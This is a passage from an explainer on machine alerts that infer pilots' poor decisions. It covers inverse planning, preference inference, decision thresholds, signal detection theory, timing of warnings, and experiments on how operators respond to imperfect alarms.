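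To make this manageable, the same paper assumes that the person knows their surroundings perfectly. In a cockpit, this assumption would rule out the case that matters, in which a pilot keeps descending because they are wrong about their height. A continued descent could then only be evidence that descending was sensible.

An example with invented values shows what the method can and can't do. An aircraft is below its approach path, and the pilot can level off or continue descending. A pilot who believes the aircraft is on the path values continuing at 3 and levelling off at 1. With β at 1, the formula gives this pilot an 88 percent chance of continuing. A pilot who knows the aircraft is low and wants a normal approach values continuing at 1 and levelling off at 3, which gives a 12 percent chance of continuing. A continued descent therefore favours the mistaken belief over this second explanation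 by about 7 to 1.

But a third pilot might know that the aircraft is low and want it there, perhaps to touch down early and leave the runway at the first exit. This pilot also values carrying on at 3, so the formula again gives 88 percent. However long the descent continues, the formula can't distinguish the pilot who is wrong about the height from the one who is low on purpose.

### An aircraft below its approach path

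The same action can result from an error, a different goal or information the machine lacks. The pilot may not have noticed the descent, or may want to touch down early. Or the controller may have said that the electronic glide path is unreliable today, in which case the pilot is correctly following the runway lights while the machine still relies on the glide path. More measurements of the descent won't show which of these explanations is right. The machine needs evidence that would differ between them, which it could get by talking to the pilot, for example.

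Suppose the machine tests three explanations for the deviation: the crew are unaware of it, they are flying the lower path deliberately, or a sensor is faulty. Most deviations of this size are deliberate, so we give the explanations invented prior probabilities of 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01, respectively. The machine makes a routine call, such as the height, which crews normally acknowledge, but nobody answers. An unaware crew, whose full attention may be on something else, would stay silent with probability 0.6, compared with only 0.05 in each of the other two cases.

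To update the probabilities, multiply each prior by its likelihood and divide by the total:

0.02 × 0.6 = 0.0120
0.97 × 0.05 = 0.0485
0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

The total is 0.061, so the probability that the crew are unaware is now 0.012 ÷ 0.061, or about 0.20. The machine then asks directly whether the crew intend to be low. Nobody answers this time either. The probability of no answer is 0.8 if the crew are unaware and 0.1 otherwise.

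| Explanation | At first | After the unanswered call | After the unanswered question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew unaware | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Deliberate | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Sensor fault | 0.01 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |

After two silences, the probability that the crew are unaware has risen from 0.02 to about 0.67. If they had answered the question, that probability would have dropped from 0.20 to about 0.05, and the machine could probably have left them alone. On these numbers, the crew would answer about three times in four.

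Getting this evidence takes time. If the question takes 2 seconds to say and the machine waits 4 seconds for a reply, an aircraft descending at 1,000 feet a minute loses 100 feet. That loss is acceptable at 1,500 feet above the ground, but at 200 feet it is half the remaining height, and the machine has to act on its estimate of 0.20 or stay silent. Asking may still help, because the question itself may make an unaware crew check their height.

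The result also depends on assumptions that are easy to get wrong. The calculation treats the two silences as independent evidence, but a crew who ignored the first call because they were talking to the controller will probably ignore the second for the same reason. If crews who are deliberately low or have a sensor fault would miss the question half the time after missing the first call, the final probability is about 0.28 instead of 0.66. The result is just as sensitive to the prior. If only 2 crews in 1,000 were unaware to begin with, the original likelihoods would give a final probability of only 0.16. A designer would need recordings of how crews respond to real calls, including on the many flights where nothing was wrong.

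### What behaviour alone cannot show

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation would remove the problem. Even an observer that knows the environment and exactly what the person will do in every situation cannot tell what the person wants.

Their argument divides a person into two parts. A reward function, R, says how much the person values each action in each situation. A planner, p, turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to recover both parts. But for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them, such as one that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

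Applied to a pilot, three of the absurd explanations in their proof look like this:

- The pilot wants nothing and merely happens to act this way.
- The pilot wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, so they never make an error.
- The pilot wants the opposite of everything they do and always picks the worst action, so they do nothing else.

A machine that adopted the second explanation would never give an alert. With the third, it would never stop.

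Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do, doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that this measure favours the absurd explanations. An absurd explanation needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines, while a realistic one has to include the details of human irrationality, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a realistic explanation from its mirror image, in which the person has the opposite goals and systematically acts against them.

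The theorem that any reward function fits any behaviour has a two-line proof. The simplicity results are less certain because they depend on choosing a "reasonable" programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex, but their arguments for this are mostly qualitative. The mirror-image result is a problem even if that conjecture is false.

The observer lacks normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. No amount of observation can supply these assumptions. People must already share them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

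I think this should worry someone designing a cockpit alert less than it might at first, because the most important assumption, that pilots want to land safely, is so easy to make. That assumption rules out all three absurd explanations, and the flight plan, the clearance and the crew's briefing supply many of the smaller goals.

It can still be unclear why a crew continued an unstable approach. They may have underestimated the danger, or they may have understood it and cared more about the delay and the fuel. Inverse planning can make this problem worse. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work showing that repeated errors mislead a machine that assumes people's errors are random. A crew who make the same poor choice every week will seem to prefer the result. Since airline crews continue nearly all unstable approaches, a machine that learned their preferences in this way would infer that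 they want to continue them. Its designers would have to decide that safety comes before punctuality, which is a value judgement they can't derive from flight data.

Similarly, asking the crew helps because the designer brings to the data a sensible assumption that pilots generally mean what they say. Without that assumption, their answers would only be more behaviour to interpret.

### Inferring a mistaken belief

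Reddy and colleagues remove one of the two unknowns, the operator's goal, by having people perform tasks whose goals are known. They then assume that any strange behaviour comes from a mistaken belief about how the system responds to the controls. A driver who skids on ice, for instance, may be steering well for a dry road.

The method first records what the person does in several tasks with known goals. It then searches for the imaginary physics under which those actions would have been nearly the best available. When the person begins a task with an unknown goal, the method uses this imaginary physics to infer where they expected each action to take them. It then chooses the action that will really take them there.

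One training task is not enough, because with a single target the search can settle on the useless theory that the person believes every button leads to the target. Reddy and colleagues deal with this by using several tasks and restricting the imaginary physics to movements that are possible in reality.

Twelve people tested the method by playing Lunar Lander, a simple game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Without assistance, they crashed often and played as though they underestimated gravity. The method inferred that they were playing as though the game ran more slowly than it did, which is consistent with underestimating gravity. When the method then corrected their commands, they made significantly more successful landings and crashed less. Asked whether their intended actions were carried out, players gave an average rating of 2.75 out of 7 without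 assistance and 5.25 with it.

Players did better with the correction, so the result doesn't depend only on the assumption about their beliefs being true. But the same people supplied the training data and took the test, and the game was much simpler than flying an airliner, with six possible actions and imaginary physics that had at most seven adjustable numbers. The method also assumes that the mistaken belief stays the same, which is more plausible for a habit than in an emergency. A pilot whose engine has just failed forms new beliefs within seconds, and nobody has a set of practice tasks from which to learn them.

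In a separate simulation, Reddy and colleagues compared their method with one that tried to learn the goal and the belief together. The combined method beat random guessing but did much worse than their method. They connect this with Armstrong's theoretical result that too many combinations of goal and belief fit the observed actions when both are unknown.

A machine that infers an operator's mistaken belief can use it to decide what an alert should say. Suppose a captain in simulator sessions must reach a set speed by 1,000 feet and regularly starts slowing down too late. The method might infer that the captain expects the aircraft to lose speed faster than it does. On a real approach, an alert could then correct this belief by giving the distance needed to slow down, whereas "too fast" would only repeat what the captain can read on the display. This is still speculation as far as the Lunar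 Lander study goes, because the study corrected the players' controls and didn't try telling them anything.

### Models that learn from past flights

In a fourth method, designers train a model on a large number of past flights to pick out actions that are unusual or that tend to come before trouble. This method doesn't use an explicit theory of goals and beliefs.

George Mason University's *Improved Aircraft Safety via Machine Learning-Generated Alert Rules*, a sheet advertising a patent, describes a system for detecting errors in an aircraft's configuration. Airliners have stalled, for example, after the autopilot or autothrottle disconnected and the crew failed to notice. The system learns from historical flight records which settings go with which conditions, such as airspeed and pitch, then calculates in real time the probability that the present configuration is an error. The sheet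 lists advantages but no accuracy figures.

Several research groups have built models of this type for landing approaches. *Application of Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning and Deep Learning in Piloted Aircraft* (Lam and Chan, 2024) reviews 32 studies published between 2013 and September 2023. The studies describe, among other things, a neural network that predicts unstable approaches in light aircraft, a system that forecasts hard landings by airliners (E-Pilot), and a model of go-arounds tested with pilots in a simulator. Most of the 32 studies were conceptual, and fewer involved empirical testing.

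Detecting unusual actions is a poor substitute for detecting error-prone ones, because pilots' rare actions include some of their best decisions as well as some of their worst. A model that flags unusual actions needs only ordinary flight records, which airlines have in great quantity. But most crews continue an unstable approach, although the rule requires them to go around, so the model would flag the few who comply and miss the rest.

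A model that predicts trouble avoids this but needs labeled examples of trouble. Hard landings are convenient because they are fairly common and an accelerometer can label them, while fatal accidents are rare and hard to label. For events between these extremes, researchers can ask experts which landing approaches were poor, but the experts' disagreements then affect what the model learns.

Gursel and colleagues separate models that describe past errors, models that predict future ones and models that recommend an action, and they note that the last kind is relatively new. The distinction matters for an alert because a forecast that this landing will probably be hard may be accurate without showing whether the pilot has a better option. To determine that, the machine must compare actions as described in the previous section, so it needs a model of what this pilot will do next.

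Even when trained on abundant data, such a model can be wrong about people outside that data. The chess network, for example, incorrectly estimated how much new players would gain from the moves it selected.

### Gaze, heart rate and EEG

The fifth method uses physiological measurements of the operator. *AI in Flight* (Gicquel, Bartheye and Fabre, 2024) proposes a monitoring system for paraglider pilots and lists what each sensor can detect. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp and gives signs of attention, mental workload and drowsiness. Variation in the time between heartbeats can indicate stress, as can sweating. A camera can track where the pilot looks, and slower eye movements with more blinking suggest fatigue.

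The proposed system is a concept based on earlier laboratory work and interviews with ten pilots, and it hasn't been tested as a whole. In one case, it would act on the pilot's state alone, because an unresponsive pilot has no plan for it to misinterpret. Accidents in speed-flying, which uses small, fast wings close to the ground, happen very quickly, so the system would fire a parachute as soon as it detected that the pilot was unresponsive.

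An operator's state is usually only loosely linked to the quality of their decisions. A tired pilot can make a good decision, and a rested, calm pilot who wrongly perceives the aircraft as too high over dark ground will descend into danger with a normal heart rate. State is evidence about how likely a poor decision is, and it may be most useful well before the critical moment. Gicquel and colleagues mention a fatal accident in 2022 in which the pilot had slept badly and was reluctant to fly. A check before take-off would have left hours to respond instead of seconds.

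The high accuracies published in this field are for recognising a person's state, not for detecting a poor decision. Lam and Chan report that a 2021 model identified pilots' mental workload from two seconds of EEG with 94 percent accuracy, and Gicquel and colleagues say that systems for detecting stress generally reach about 95 percent.

These results are also hard to carry over to a cockpit. EEG signals differ between people, so classifying a pilot's state is easier for a model trained on recordings from that pilot. Lam and Chan single out one study for its emphasis that a real-time system must work on people whose data it was not trained on. Simulator sessions designed to be easy or hard may also differ from ordinary flights, in which workload rises gradually and for many reasons. Laboratory tests often include many examples of each state, whereas dangerous states are rare in actual flights.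 If a detector correctly classifies 94 percent of both dangerous and safe states, and 1 pilot in 100 is in a dangerous state, only about one in seven of its alerts will be correct.

A more promising use is to find out whether a pilot has noticed a particular thing. Gicquel and colleagues describe an experiment in which people in a simulated flight had to detect rare alarm sounds. Participants missed more alarms when their mental workload was high, and a program could use their brain activity to classify alarms as detected or missed. A machine with that information could repeat an alert that the pilot had missed.

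Gaze could be used in a similar way for the aircraft below its approach path. Suppose an unaware pilot has a 70 percent chance of not having looked at the altitude or glide path display for the last ten seconds, compared with 20 percent for a pilot who is low on purpose or dealing with a faulty sensor. Together with the unanswered routine call, this would raise the probability that the crew are unaware from 0.20 to about 0.46. It is weaker evidence than an unanswered question, but the camera has already collected it, so the aircraft loses no height while the machine waits for a reply. The method can still be wrong in both directions, because a pilot can look at an altimeter without taking in the number, or judge the height well by looking out of the window.

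## When a warning is worth giving

The methods for inferring a poor decision produce a probability, such as the 0.20 chance that the crew of the low aircraft haven't noticed their height. A designer has to choose how high that probability must be before the machine gives an alert. The choice depends on how much the alert would help if the decision is poor and how much harm it would do if the decision is good.

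### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the decision is poor. Let B be the expected benefit of an alert if it is poor, and C the cost of a needless alert if it isn't. If silence counts as zero, the expected value of an alert is

p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is positive when p × (B + C) is greater than C, which gives the basic rule: alert when

p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose a correct alert does 99 units of good and a needless one does 1 unit of harm. The machine should then give the alert whenever the probability that something is wrong exceeds 1 percent, so it should do so even when there is a 98 percent chance that all is well. A needless "go around" does much more harm than a needless question, because the crew may abandon a good approach. If that harm is 33 units, the threshold rises to 25 percent. At a probability of 20 percent, the machine should put the question to the crew of the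 low aircraft but shouldn't tell them to go around.

The same rule appears in medicine. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013, first presented in 1991) compares treating a patient with not treating. It plots the expected value of each choice as a line against the probability of disease. The lines cross at a threshold, p\*, which equals C ÷ (B + C), where C is the harm of treating a healthy patient and B is the gain from treating a sick one.

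To get numbers for B and C, they asked an emergency physician (Rutledge himself) to imagine being the patient. He had to choose between treatment after a given delay and a gamble that would either cure him at once or kill him instantly and painlessly. The chance of death at which he had no preference measured how bad the delayed treatment was, in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death). An airline would need some equivalent, because it can't apply the rule until somebody has decided how many needless go-arounds are worth accepting to avoid one overrun.

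### Why the benefit shrinks

B is usually much smaller than the harm at stake, because an alert helps only if the operator would otherwise have missed the problem, acts on the alert, and still has time to recover. If it were certain that the decision was poor, B would be the gain Q − V multiplied by the probability that the operator complies.

The alert worth 99 units when the crew follow it has a threshold of 1 percent. If they follow it one time in three, B falls to 33 and the threshold rises to about 3 percent. If they follow it one time in ten, the threshold is about 9 percent. When there is no time left to recover, B is zero and the threshold is 100 percent, so no amount of certainty justifies the alert, because it could only distract the crew when they need their attention for something else.

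These figures hold C fixed, which makes the alert look slightly worse than it is, because a crew who ignore a needless "go around" lose a moment's attention but don't fly the go-around. The worst case is an operator who ignores the correct alerts and obeys the wrong ones. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) report in *The Value of AI Advice* that people make both errors.

They also point out that advice can improve a decision only by contradicting it, and that experts take time to reconcile the contradiction with their own judgement. Radiologists, one of their examples, can take that time, but a crew at 500 feet would be using seconds they need for the recovery.

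### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory describes how well any detector, human or machine, separates two kinds of case when the evidence for them overlaps. Here, a detector can catch a poor decision (a hit) or miss it, and it can give a false alarm on a good decision or correctly give no warning.

*Sensitivity* measures how far apart the evidence for the two kinds of case lies. Its usual symbol is d′, and Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, gives the formula

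d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance along a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means that the detector is guessing. The *threshold* is the amount of evidence at which the detector gives an alert, and the designer can set it anywhere without changing the sensitivity.

Zhou's simulated baggage scanner, which sorts X-ray images into four grades from "danger" to "safe", illustrates the difference. The table shows totals of the numbers Zhou expected for the middle of three versions of the scanner, in 100 bags of which 30 contain a forbidden item. These numbers are design settings that Zhou calculated before the experiment.

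| Grades that count as an alert | Items caught, of 30 | Items missed | Safe bags flagged, of 70 | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Danger" only | 17 | 13 | 5 | 77% |
| "Danger" and "warning" | 24 | 6 | 14 | 63% |
| Everything except "safe" | 28 | 2 | 30 | 48% |

All three rows describe the same scanner, with a d′ of about 1.7. With a lower threshold, it catches 11 more items but also flags 25 more safe bags. To reduce both kinds of error, the designer needs better evidence. Zhou's best version has a d′ of 2.56. At its standard threshold, it catches 27 items and flags 7 safe bags, compared with 24 and 14 for the middle version.

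Standard signal detection theory assumes that each case clearly belongs to one of two categories. This works for deciding whether a bag contains a knife, but an approach flown 21 knots too fast is hardly different from one flown 19 knots too fast. In *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) propose a mathematical way to express doubt about which category an event belongs to. In scoring a system that alerts operators to poor decisions, catching a marginally poor decision would then count for less than catching a reckless one.

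### One poor decision in a thousand

In Zhou's simulation, 30 percent of the bags contained a forbidden item. Poor decisions by trained operators are much rarer, and this changes what an alert means. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is poor, and a detector catches 99 percent of the poor decisions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones. In 100,000 decisions there are

- 100 poor decisions, of which the detector flags 99
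- 99,900 good decisions, of which it flags 999

Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts are correct, so the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) is about 9 percent. For half the alerts to be correct, the false alarms would have to fall to 99, a rate of about 0.1 percent.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) point out in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that collisions are so rare that even if a car's warning system has a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate, the probability that a given alarm signals a real collision can be low. Drivers dislike false warnings, so a detector that performs very well in testing may be unwelcome on the road.

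The invented detector is extremely good, with a d′ of about 4.7, far above that of Zhou's best scanner. Raising its threshold until half its alerts are correct would make it miss about 6 poor decisions in 100 instead of 1, but would also remove nine-tenths of the false alarms. That seems a good exchange. However, the calculation assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve even in the rarest cases, and a designer would need an enormous amount of data to check this.

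A rare condition also demands stronger evidence. If b is the base rate, the evidence must be more likely with a poor decision than with a good one by a factor of at least

(C ÷ B) × (1 − b) ÷ b

With a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and the original values of 99 and 1, a warning is worth giving if the evidence is at least about 10 times as likely with a poor decision as with a good one. A base rate of 1 in 20 is already above the 1 percent threshold, so the evidence needs to be only about one-fifth as likely with a poor decision as with a good one.

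By the threshold rule, a 9 percent chance of being correct is enough to justify the average alert, because the threshold is only 1 percent. Each alert is worth about 8 units on average. A smoke alarm is worth having for the same reason, although toast sets off most of the alarms in an ordinary kitchen. But this holds only if the operator keeps responding. If so many false alarms lead the crew to follow only one alert in ten, the threshold rises to just over 9 percent and the average alert becomes slightly worse than silence.

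*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) cites Sorkin and Woods, who showed that a person and an alarm together may do better than the person alone only if the alarm's false-alarm rate is relatively low. Designers who lower the alarm's threshold to avoid every miss could therefore make the combined performance worse.

A designer can also change the base rate by choosing which decisions the machine monitors. If the detector runs only in situations where 1 decision in 20 is poor, about 84 percent of its alerts will be correct at the same hit and false-alarm rates. But the detector will miss any poor decision made in a situation that looks ordinary.

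### The last useful moment

So far the alert has had no clock attached. Suppose an aircraft will hit a ridge in 20 seconds unless the pilot changes course. The pilot needs 5 seconds to hear the alert, understand it and begin to act, and the aircraft needs another 7 seconds to get clear. The last useful moment is then

20 − 5 − 7 = 8 seconds from now

An automatic recovery doesn't have to allow 5 seconds for the pilot, so it can wait until 13 seconds from now. Auto GCAS therefore triggers very late.

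The 8-second limit is approximate because pilots' reaction times vary. If 5 seconds is the typical reaction time, about half of pilots will need longer, and an alert at 8 seconds will be too late for them. A pilot who is busy with the radio and takes 9 seconds to react needs the alert within 4. B therefore falls gradually as the alert is delayed, and reaches zero only when even the fastest pilot couldn't recover.

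Experiments with drivers suggest how long before a collision a warning is most useful. *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* describes an earlier study in which 30 people each drove through 16 collision scenarios in a city. Warnings given 5 to 8 seconds before the collision improved safety the most. In *Driving-Simulator-Based Test on the Effectiveness of Auditory Red-Light Running Vehicle Warning System*, audible warnings about other drivers running red lights also worked better when they came earlier. The figures for cars don't apply to an aircraft, which takes longer to respond, but a designer could use the same kind of experiment to find figures for aircraft.

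### Deciding whether to wait

Deciding how long the machine should wait to see whether the pilot turns is an optimal stopping problem. At each moment, the machine can act on the evidence it has or lose time by observing further. It should keep observing only while the better evidence is worth more than the lost time.

In the ridge example, we can assume a 20 percent chance that the pilot hasn't noticed the ridge. Recovery is worth 100 units and a needless alert is worth minus 10. Pilots who have noticed the ridge will begin to turn, 80 percent within 4 seconds and 95 percent within 8, while those who haven't noticed it won't turn. The machine gives no alert if it detects a turn.

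| When the machine alerts | Chance that an unaware pilot recovers | Chance of a needless alert | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 95% | 80% | 11.0 |
| After 4 seconds, if no turn | 90% | 16% | 16.4 |
| After 8 seconds, if no turn | 50% | 4% | 9.6 |

The entry for 4 seconds, for example, is 0.20 × 90 − 0.16 × 10. Waiting 4 seconds is best because it removes most of the needless alerts and hardly reduces the chance of recovery. Waiting another 4 seconds removes a few more but loses nearly half the pilots who needed help.

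If the penalty for a needless alert were 1 unit instead of 10, the best time to alert would be now, with an expected value of 18.2 compared with 17.8 after 4 seconds. So a quiet or easily dismissed alert should come early, and a disruptive one should come only once there is better evidence. All the probabilities here are invented, and a real system would need measurements of how soon pilots who know about a ridge begin to turn.

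Horvitz and Rutledge built a program, Protos, that solved a version of this problem for emergency medicine. Protos recommended whether to give a patient a dangerous ventilation treatment that would help with a life-threatening breathing disorder but was unnecessary for a minor one. It calculated upper and lower limits on the probability of the serious disorder, and these limits moved closer together the longer it ran. The treatment lost value during that time, so the threshold p\* rose.

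At each step, Protos estimated whether a little more calculation would be worth the delay. In the first case it stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against the treatment. The finished calculation would have led to the same recommendation, though Horvitz and Rutledge note that this doesn't always happen. The researchers then made delay less harmful and ran the case again. This time Protos continued for 40 seconds, until even the upper limit was below the threshold and further calculation couldn't change the recommendation.

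Protos spent its time calculating and gathered no new information about the patient. A modern computer would probably finish such a small calculation almost at once. The delay is harder to shorten in a cockpit, because the machine has to wait for the pilot to do something. Protos also looked only one step ahead, so it could stop too early, since one more second may be worth nothing by itself even when five more would settle the question.

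### What to show a flight engineer

Even a display that makes no recommendation takes time to read. In *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, Horvitz and Barry (2013) describe work on this problem at NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston in the early to mid-1990s. Their system, Vista, helped the engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines.

An engineer who saw a fault during an engine burn had to choose between continuing the burn, stopping it or rerouting the fuel. Continuing could destroy the engine or the Shuttle. Stopping before the Shuttle reached its target speed could force it to ditch in the ocean. Either mistake could be disastrous, so the engineers couldn't simply set a low threshold for stopping.

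Horvitz and Barry calculate the value of showing an extra piece of information by comparing two forecasts. The first predicts what the engineer will do with the present display, and the second predicts what the engineer will do with the extra information and the extra reading time. The machine values both sets of actions using everything it knows, including data that the engineer can't see. In simplified form,

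value of showing it = (average value of the engineer's likely actions with it, taken later) − (average value of the engineer's likely actions without it, taken sooner)

Suppose the engineer has a 60 percent chance of correctly stopping a burn, and stopping it immediately is worth 100 units. A graph of the tank pressure would raise the chance to 80 percent, but the time spent reading it would reduce the value of stopping to 90. The machine should show the graph, because the expected value is 0.8 × 90 = 72 with it and 0.6 × 100 = 60 without it. If the graph were so cluttered that the delay reduced the value to 70, the expected value would be 56, and the machine should not show it.

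Information that leaves the engineer's action unchanged has no value in this calculation, however relevant it is, and still takes time to read.

The forecasts require a model of the engineer, much like the human policy described earlier. Horvitz and Barry started with a probability network representing expert knowledge of the engines, including how sensors fail. Instructors then removed the distinctions that trainees tended not to know about and adjusted the probabilities. This took a lot of work, and for live missions, where only experts made the decisions, they preferred a simpler measure that assumed expert judgement.

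A version of Vista went into service in 1993. When the probability of a fault passed a small threshold, Vista listed the possible faults by likelihood and the possible actions by expected value. Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, but they don't measure whether the engineers made decisions better or sooner. The newer method of choosing what to show was still a prototype.

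### Silence, a question or action

The threshold rule compares an alert with silence, but a machine may have other options. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, credit Eric Horvitz's 1999 and 2003 papers with introducing expected utility as a way to weigh the benefits of an AI system's help against its drawbacks. In Horvitz's account, the machine can act, ask the person or do nothing, and should choose the option with the highest expected value at the current probability.

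Here is an example with invented values.

| Option | Value if the decision is poor | Value if the decision is good |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 40 | −1 |
| Act | 90 | −30 |

Asking is better than staying silent when p is above 1 ÷ 41, or about 2 percent. Acting is better than asking when 90p − 30(1 − p) is greater than 40p − (1 − p), which happens when p is above about 37 percent. So the machine should stay silent below 2 percent, ask between 2 and 37 percent, and act above 37 percent. For the low aircraft, the machine should ask after the unanswered call, when the probability is 20 percent, and act after the unanswered question, when it is 66 percent.

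The machine should stop asking questions once the crew no longer have time to answer and then recover. It must then either act or stay silent, and with these values it should act above 25 percent. Between 2 and 25 percent it should now stay silent, although it should have asked a few seconds earlier. At 30 percent it should now act, although acting would have been too drastic before.

In the calculation, taking the controls is one more option, with a penalty of −30. That penalty has to include whatever the crew lose when a machine overrules a sound decision, and different people would value that loss very differently.

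### Effects on the next alert

An alert can be worth giving by itself and still do harm by using up attention that the operator will need later. Suppose a designer allows only a few alerts per flight. Each one then has an extra cost, L, the value of the later alert that it may displace. The machine should give an alert only if its expected value is greater than L, so the rule becomes

p > (C + L) ÷ (B + C)

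With the original values of 99 and 1, setting L to 9 raises the threshold from 1 percent to 10 percent. L should be high at the start of a busy approach and almost zero at the end, when few alerts are still to come. L is hard to choose because the designer has to estimate the value of future alerts.

Steyvers and Mayer avoid choosing such a penalty by modelling how advice affects the person. In their model, a person makes a series of decisions, some in familiar situations and some in unfamiliar ones. The person is always right in familiar situations and right 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar ones. If the machine gives advice, the person follows it with a probability called *engagement*, which changes after each decision:

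- If the person would have been right anyway, the advice was redundant and engagement falls by 30 percent.
- If the advice corrects an error, engagement moves 30 percent of the way back towards 1.
- If the person makes an error, either while ignoring advice or while the machine is silent, engagement recovers by the same proportion.

Engagement that starts at 1 falls to about 0.17 after five redundant pieces of advice. The person will then probably ignore the sixth, even if it matters. The machine can't observe engagement directly, so it estimates engagement from the person's decisions. It looks several steps ahead before choosing whether to give advice.

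The selective policy gave no advice in familiar situations. In an illustrative run of 100 decisions, the person was right 91 percent of the time under this policy, 85 percent with constant advice and 77 percent with none. In further simulations with the same basic settings, the advantage over constant advice was smaller, at 86.6 percent to 83.6 percent. When Steyvers and Mayer lowered the person's accuracy in familiar situations to 80 percent, the best policy was to give advice every time. Withholding advice to preserve attention therefore makes sense only when the operator hardly needs the advice.

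The study had no human participants, and Steyvers and Mayer say that behavioural tests are still to come. The third rule above would also be worrying on a flight deck. In the model, an error made while the machine is silent restores the person's attention, so letting the error happen has some benefit. The model also counts every error as equally bad, but an error that restores a pilot's attention could also kill him. At a minimum, a designer would have to make the machine give a warning whenever the possible harm was severe.

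The model also assumes that advice is never wrong, so that a person who follows it is always right. If advice is correct with probability q and the person alone is right with probability h, the immediate gain from giving it is

engagement × (q − h)

With q at 0.9, advice in an unfamiliar situation still has a large benefit, because h is only 0.3. In a familiar situation, where h is 1, the gain is negative, especially for the person who pays most attention. The machine should stay silent there, because advice would waste the person's attention and might now also lead them to abandon a correct decision.

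High engagement is also no longer good in itself. The ideal operator would follow advice when it is likely to be right and reject it otherwise, and a single number can't represent that. The model would also need a rule for operators who follow advice and discover that it was wrong, who presumably should trust the next piece less. A machine that kept their engagement high regardless would encourage automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine against other available evidence.

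Wolczynski and colleagues account for wrong advice by estimating how likely the person is to be right, how likely the advice is to be right and how likely the person is to accept it. Their method withholds advice when the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit. In tests that combined real data sets with simulated human behaviour, the method added more value than advisers trained only for accuracy. Under this approach, a less accurate adviser can be better for a particular expert if it is accurate on the cases that expert tends to get wrong.

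The method needs data on each expert's decisions, confidence and willingness to accept advice. A radiologist might produce enough data in an ordinary year, but a pilot may never have faced the emergency in question. Few designers of any kind of AI assistant have modelled the user so far. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works on such systems and found that only 10 represented uncertainty about the human, mostly through coarse measures such as fixed traits or self-reports.

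## Laboratory experiments on alarms that are sometimes wrong

About forty years of laboratory experiments can help designers predict how operators will respond to imperfect alerts. In a typical experiment, a volunteer uses a joystick to keep a moving target centred while also watching for faults with the help of an alarm of known accuracy. Volunteers ignore correct alarms, act on incorrect ones, and sometimes don't hear the alarm at all.

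### Crying wolf

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied how false alarms destroy credibility, an effect he called "cry wolf" in 1984. In his experiments, people who had expected an electric shock that never came showed less fear the next time he threatened them with one.

In experiments by James Bliss and his colleagues, most volunteers roughly matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, answering about three-quarters of the alarms when three-quarters were true. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) reports that just under 10 percent ignored every alarm from a system that was right 25 percent of the time and answered every alarm from one that was right 75 percent of the time.

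Matching is less accurate than answering every alarm when most alarms are true. If 70 percent of alarms are true and the operator has no other evidence, answering all of them is right 70 percent of the time, while answering a random 70 percent is right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). By the threshold rule, an operator who can't tell one alarm from another should answer all of them or none.

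Operators are less likely to ignore an alarm when they can check whether it is true. Manzey and colleagues tested this in four experiments with a simulated chemical plant, in which between 10 and 90 percent of alarms were true. When volunteers could not check, many ignored alarms that were usually false. When they could look up the true state of the plant, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took extra effort. But when the experimenters made the volunteers' other task harder, the volunteers went back to ignoring alarms.

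A crew at 200 feet has a demanding task and no time to check whether an alarm is correct, so they are more like the volunteers who ignored alarms. Their alarms may also be only as reliable as the least reliable ones Manzey tested. In the earlier one-in-a-thousand example, only 9 percent of the detector's alerts were correct. Those alerts were still worth answering, but people in these experiments tended to ignore alarms that were so rarely correct.

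### False alarms and misses

An operator depends on an alarm in two ways. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* is taking its silence to mean that nothing is wrong. In theory, false alarms reduce only compliance, and misses reduce only reliance. If an alarm often sounds when there is no fault but never misses one, the operator can still safely ignore the gauges while it is silent.

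*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports an experiment with 32 students. Each student tracked a target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. A fault occurred in 40 of the 80 trials, and some of the students had an aid that alerted them by voice. Two versions of the aid were imperfect. Each was right in 60 percent of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

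| Group | True alarms | False alarms | Missed faults | Students' sensitivity to faults (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | – | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect aid | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 |
| Aid prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 |
| Aid prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 |

The students whose aid gave false alarms were significantly worse at detecting faults than those with no aid. The students whose aid missed faults didn't differ reliably from the unaided group.

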